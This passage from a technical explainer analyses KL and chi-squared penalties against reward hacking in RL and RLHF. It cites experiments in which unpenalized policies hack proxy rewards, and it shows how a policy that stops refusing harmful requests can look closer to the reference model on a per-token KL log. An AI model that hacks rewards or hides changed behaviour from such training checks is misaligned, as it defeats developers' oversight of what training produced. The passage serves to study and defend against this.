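$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1.$$

With each reward's gain measured in standard deviations under the reference model, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof splits the proxy reward into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder with variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than that quantity's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the largest possible increase in the remainder from the proxy gain gives a lower bound on the true reward's contribution.

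If $\rho$ is 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement whenever the chi-squared divergence is below about 5.3. The table compares the two divergences for three changes.

| Change to the reference model's behavior | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of responses become one with reference probability $e^{-50}$ | 0.44 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Best-of-4 sampling | 0.64 | 1.3 |
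| Every response opens with the fixed greeting | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ |

For best-of-4, the proxy gain is about 1.03 standard deviations if rewards are normal, so the true gain is at least 0.59. The dangerous rare response has an enormous chi-squared divergence and rightly gets no guarantee, but the same is true of the harmless greeting. Chi-squared penalizes rare text much more heavily than KL does, but neither measure distinguishes dangerous rare text from harmless rare text.

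Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference takes similar actions at each step, but its patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that, for a broad class of divergences, penalizing the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward.

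A policy with a small KL per step can still behave very differently from the reference model, because small differences accumulate over many steps. Suppose the policy has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the reference model has a 1% chance. The KL per step is only 0.004 nats, but after 100 steps the policy has a 13% chance of having avoided the mistake, compared with 37% for the reference model.

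This distinction matters for agents, whose later situations depend on their earlier actions and on how the environment responds. It disappears for a chatbot that writes one reply to a prompt, because the prompt and the reply are the whole situation.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. To penalize divergence over visited situations, they trained a second network to distinguish situations the policy visited from those the reference policy visited. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. In the table, "visits" means pairs of situations and actions.

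| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Toy grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
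| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the worst reward hacking. Penalizing differences from the reference policy in which states were visited made a large difference in glucose control, where penalizing differences in actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. Switching from KL to chi-squared usually mattered less, although it helped a lot in the grid world.

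In the RLHF test, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained against a very small reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The KL and chi-squared penalties had similar median win rates over the starting model, but chi-squared was more consistent. Its win rates ranged from 52% to 54%, while those of the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one of the five seeds hacked the reward.

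That seed is weak evidence against the usual penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues put the k3 estimator in the loss, which only weakly restrains text that the policy overproduces, while their chi-squared loss restrains it strongly. A version with k1 in the reward would have tested the reverse KL more fairly.

### Where the KL falls within a response

The penalty also has to act on the tokens that determine what a response does, which may be a small minority. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a way to find the tokens that training changed. It takes a response from the trained model and checks how the pretrained model ranks each token in the same context. A position is "unshifted" if the pretrained model ranks its token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

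*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied this measure to models trained on reasoning and mathematics.

| | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| After GRPO | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The few tokens that shifted after GRPO were mostly words important to computation and reasoning. Other comparisons also found that the differences cluster. *Nudging* (2024) reports that pretrained and chat models disagree mostly where the pretrained model is unsure. The pretrained model's top probability was below one half at only 11% of positions, but those positions included over 80% of the disagreements. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a small ordinary chat model and found that they differed mainly in "thinking cues" at the start of sentences. The two models also differ in size, so the pattern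 can't be attributed to reasoning training alone.

Token ranks are a rough guide to KL. If a token's probability rises from 51% to 99%, it stays in first place and counts as unshifted, but the KL at that position is about 0.6 nats if there is only one alternative. A model can lose much of its variety this way while nearly every position remains unshifted. Conversely, when two tokens with probabilities of 51% and 49% swap places, the ranking changes but the KL is less than 0.001 nats.

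Still, a few tokens can determine the rest of a response. Suppose the reference model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. The policy reverses these probabilities and otherwise continues as the reference model would. The KL is 4.5 nats, all of it at the first token. Averaged over a 500-token response, that is 0.009 nats per token. A policy that refuses as often as the reference model but changes its wording slightly throughout could easily have 0.05 nats per token. The policy that rarely refuses would look more than five times closer to the reference model on a training log that reports the average KL per token.

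If one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request of this kind, the reversal adds 0.0045 nats to the whole-response KL averaged over prompts.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe a change that tests of ordinary behavior would also miss. They trained models to favor one side of everyday value choices, such as individual autonomy over the interests of a group. As training went on, the models became less able to answer from the opposing point of view, even when explicitly prompted to. In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognize which answer matched the requested view. In only a small share did it recognize the matching answer but refuse to give it.

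Training used only multiple-choice questions with two answers, but the models also lost this ability on topics left out of training and, later, in free-form responses. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely, always choosing one of them adds only 0.69 nats to the KL.

### What KL is still good for

KL is still useful. Training already produces the policy's log-probabilities, so measuring KL requires only the reference model's probabilities for the same text, not human labels or a list of behaviors to test. Developers have no comparable measure of similarity to humans that they could compute at every training step.

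KL is also informative when the training setup stays the same. Dierking and colleagues found that a weaker penalty led to a greater loss of steerability after the same number of steps, in both their reinforcement learning and DPO runs. Their reinforcement learning code computed the KL exactly over the two possible answers, so estimation error can't explain the pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, within one setup, KL on the new task predicted forgetting well. But Dierking and colleagues say that their measures of training pressure only rank settings within a setup and can't be compared across methods. The same caution applies to KL, since different optimizers can produce very different results at the same KL.

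Developers can also examine the log-ratios of individual responses as well as their average. In the first example, the dangerous response has a log-ratio of about 45 nats, while the others are all close to zero. A sample of 500 responses would have a more than 99% chance of including the dangerous one. The average KL would still be only about 0.44 nats, but a list of the responses with the largest log-ratios would put the dangerous one at the top, where a person could read it. The list would also include the harmless greeting, so someone would still have to judge which changes matter.
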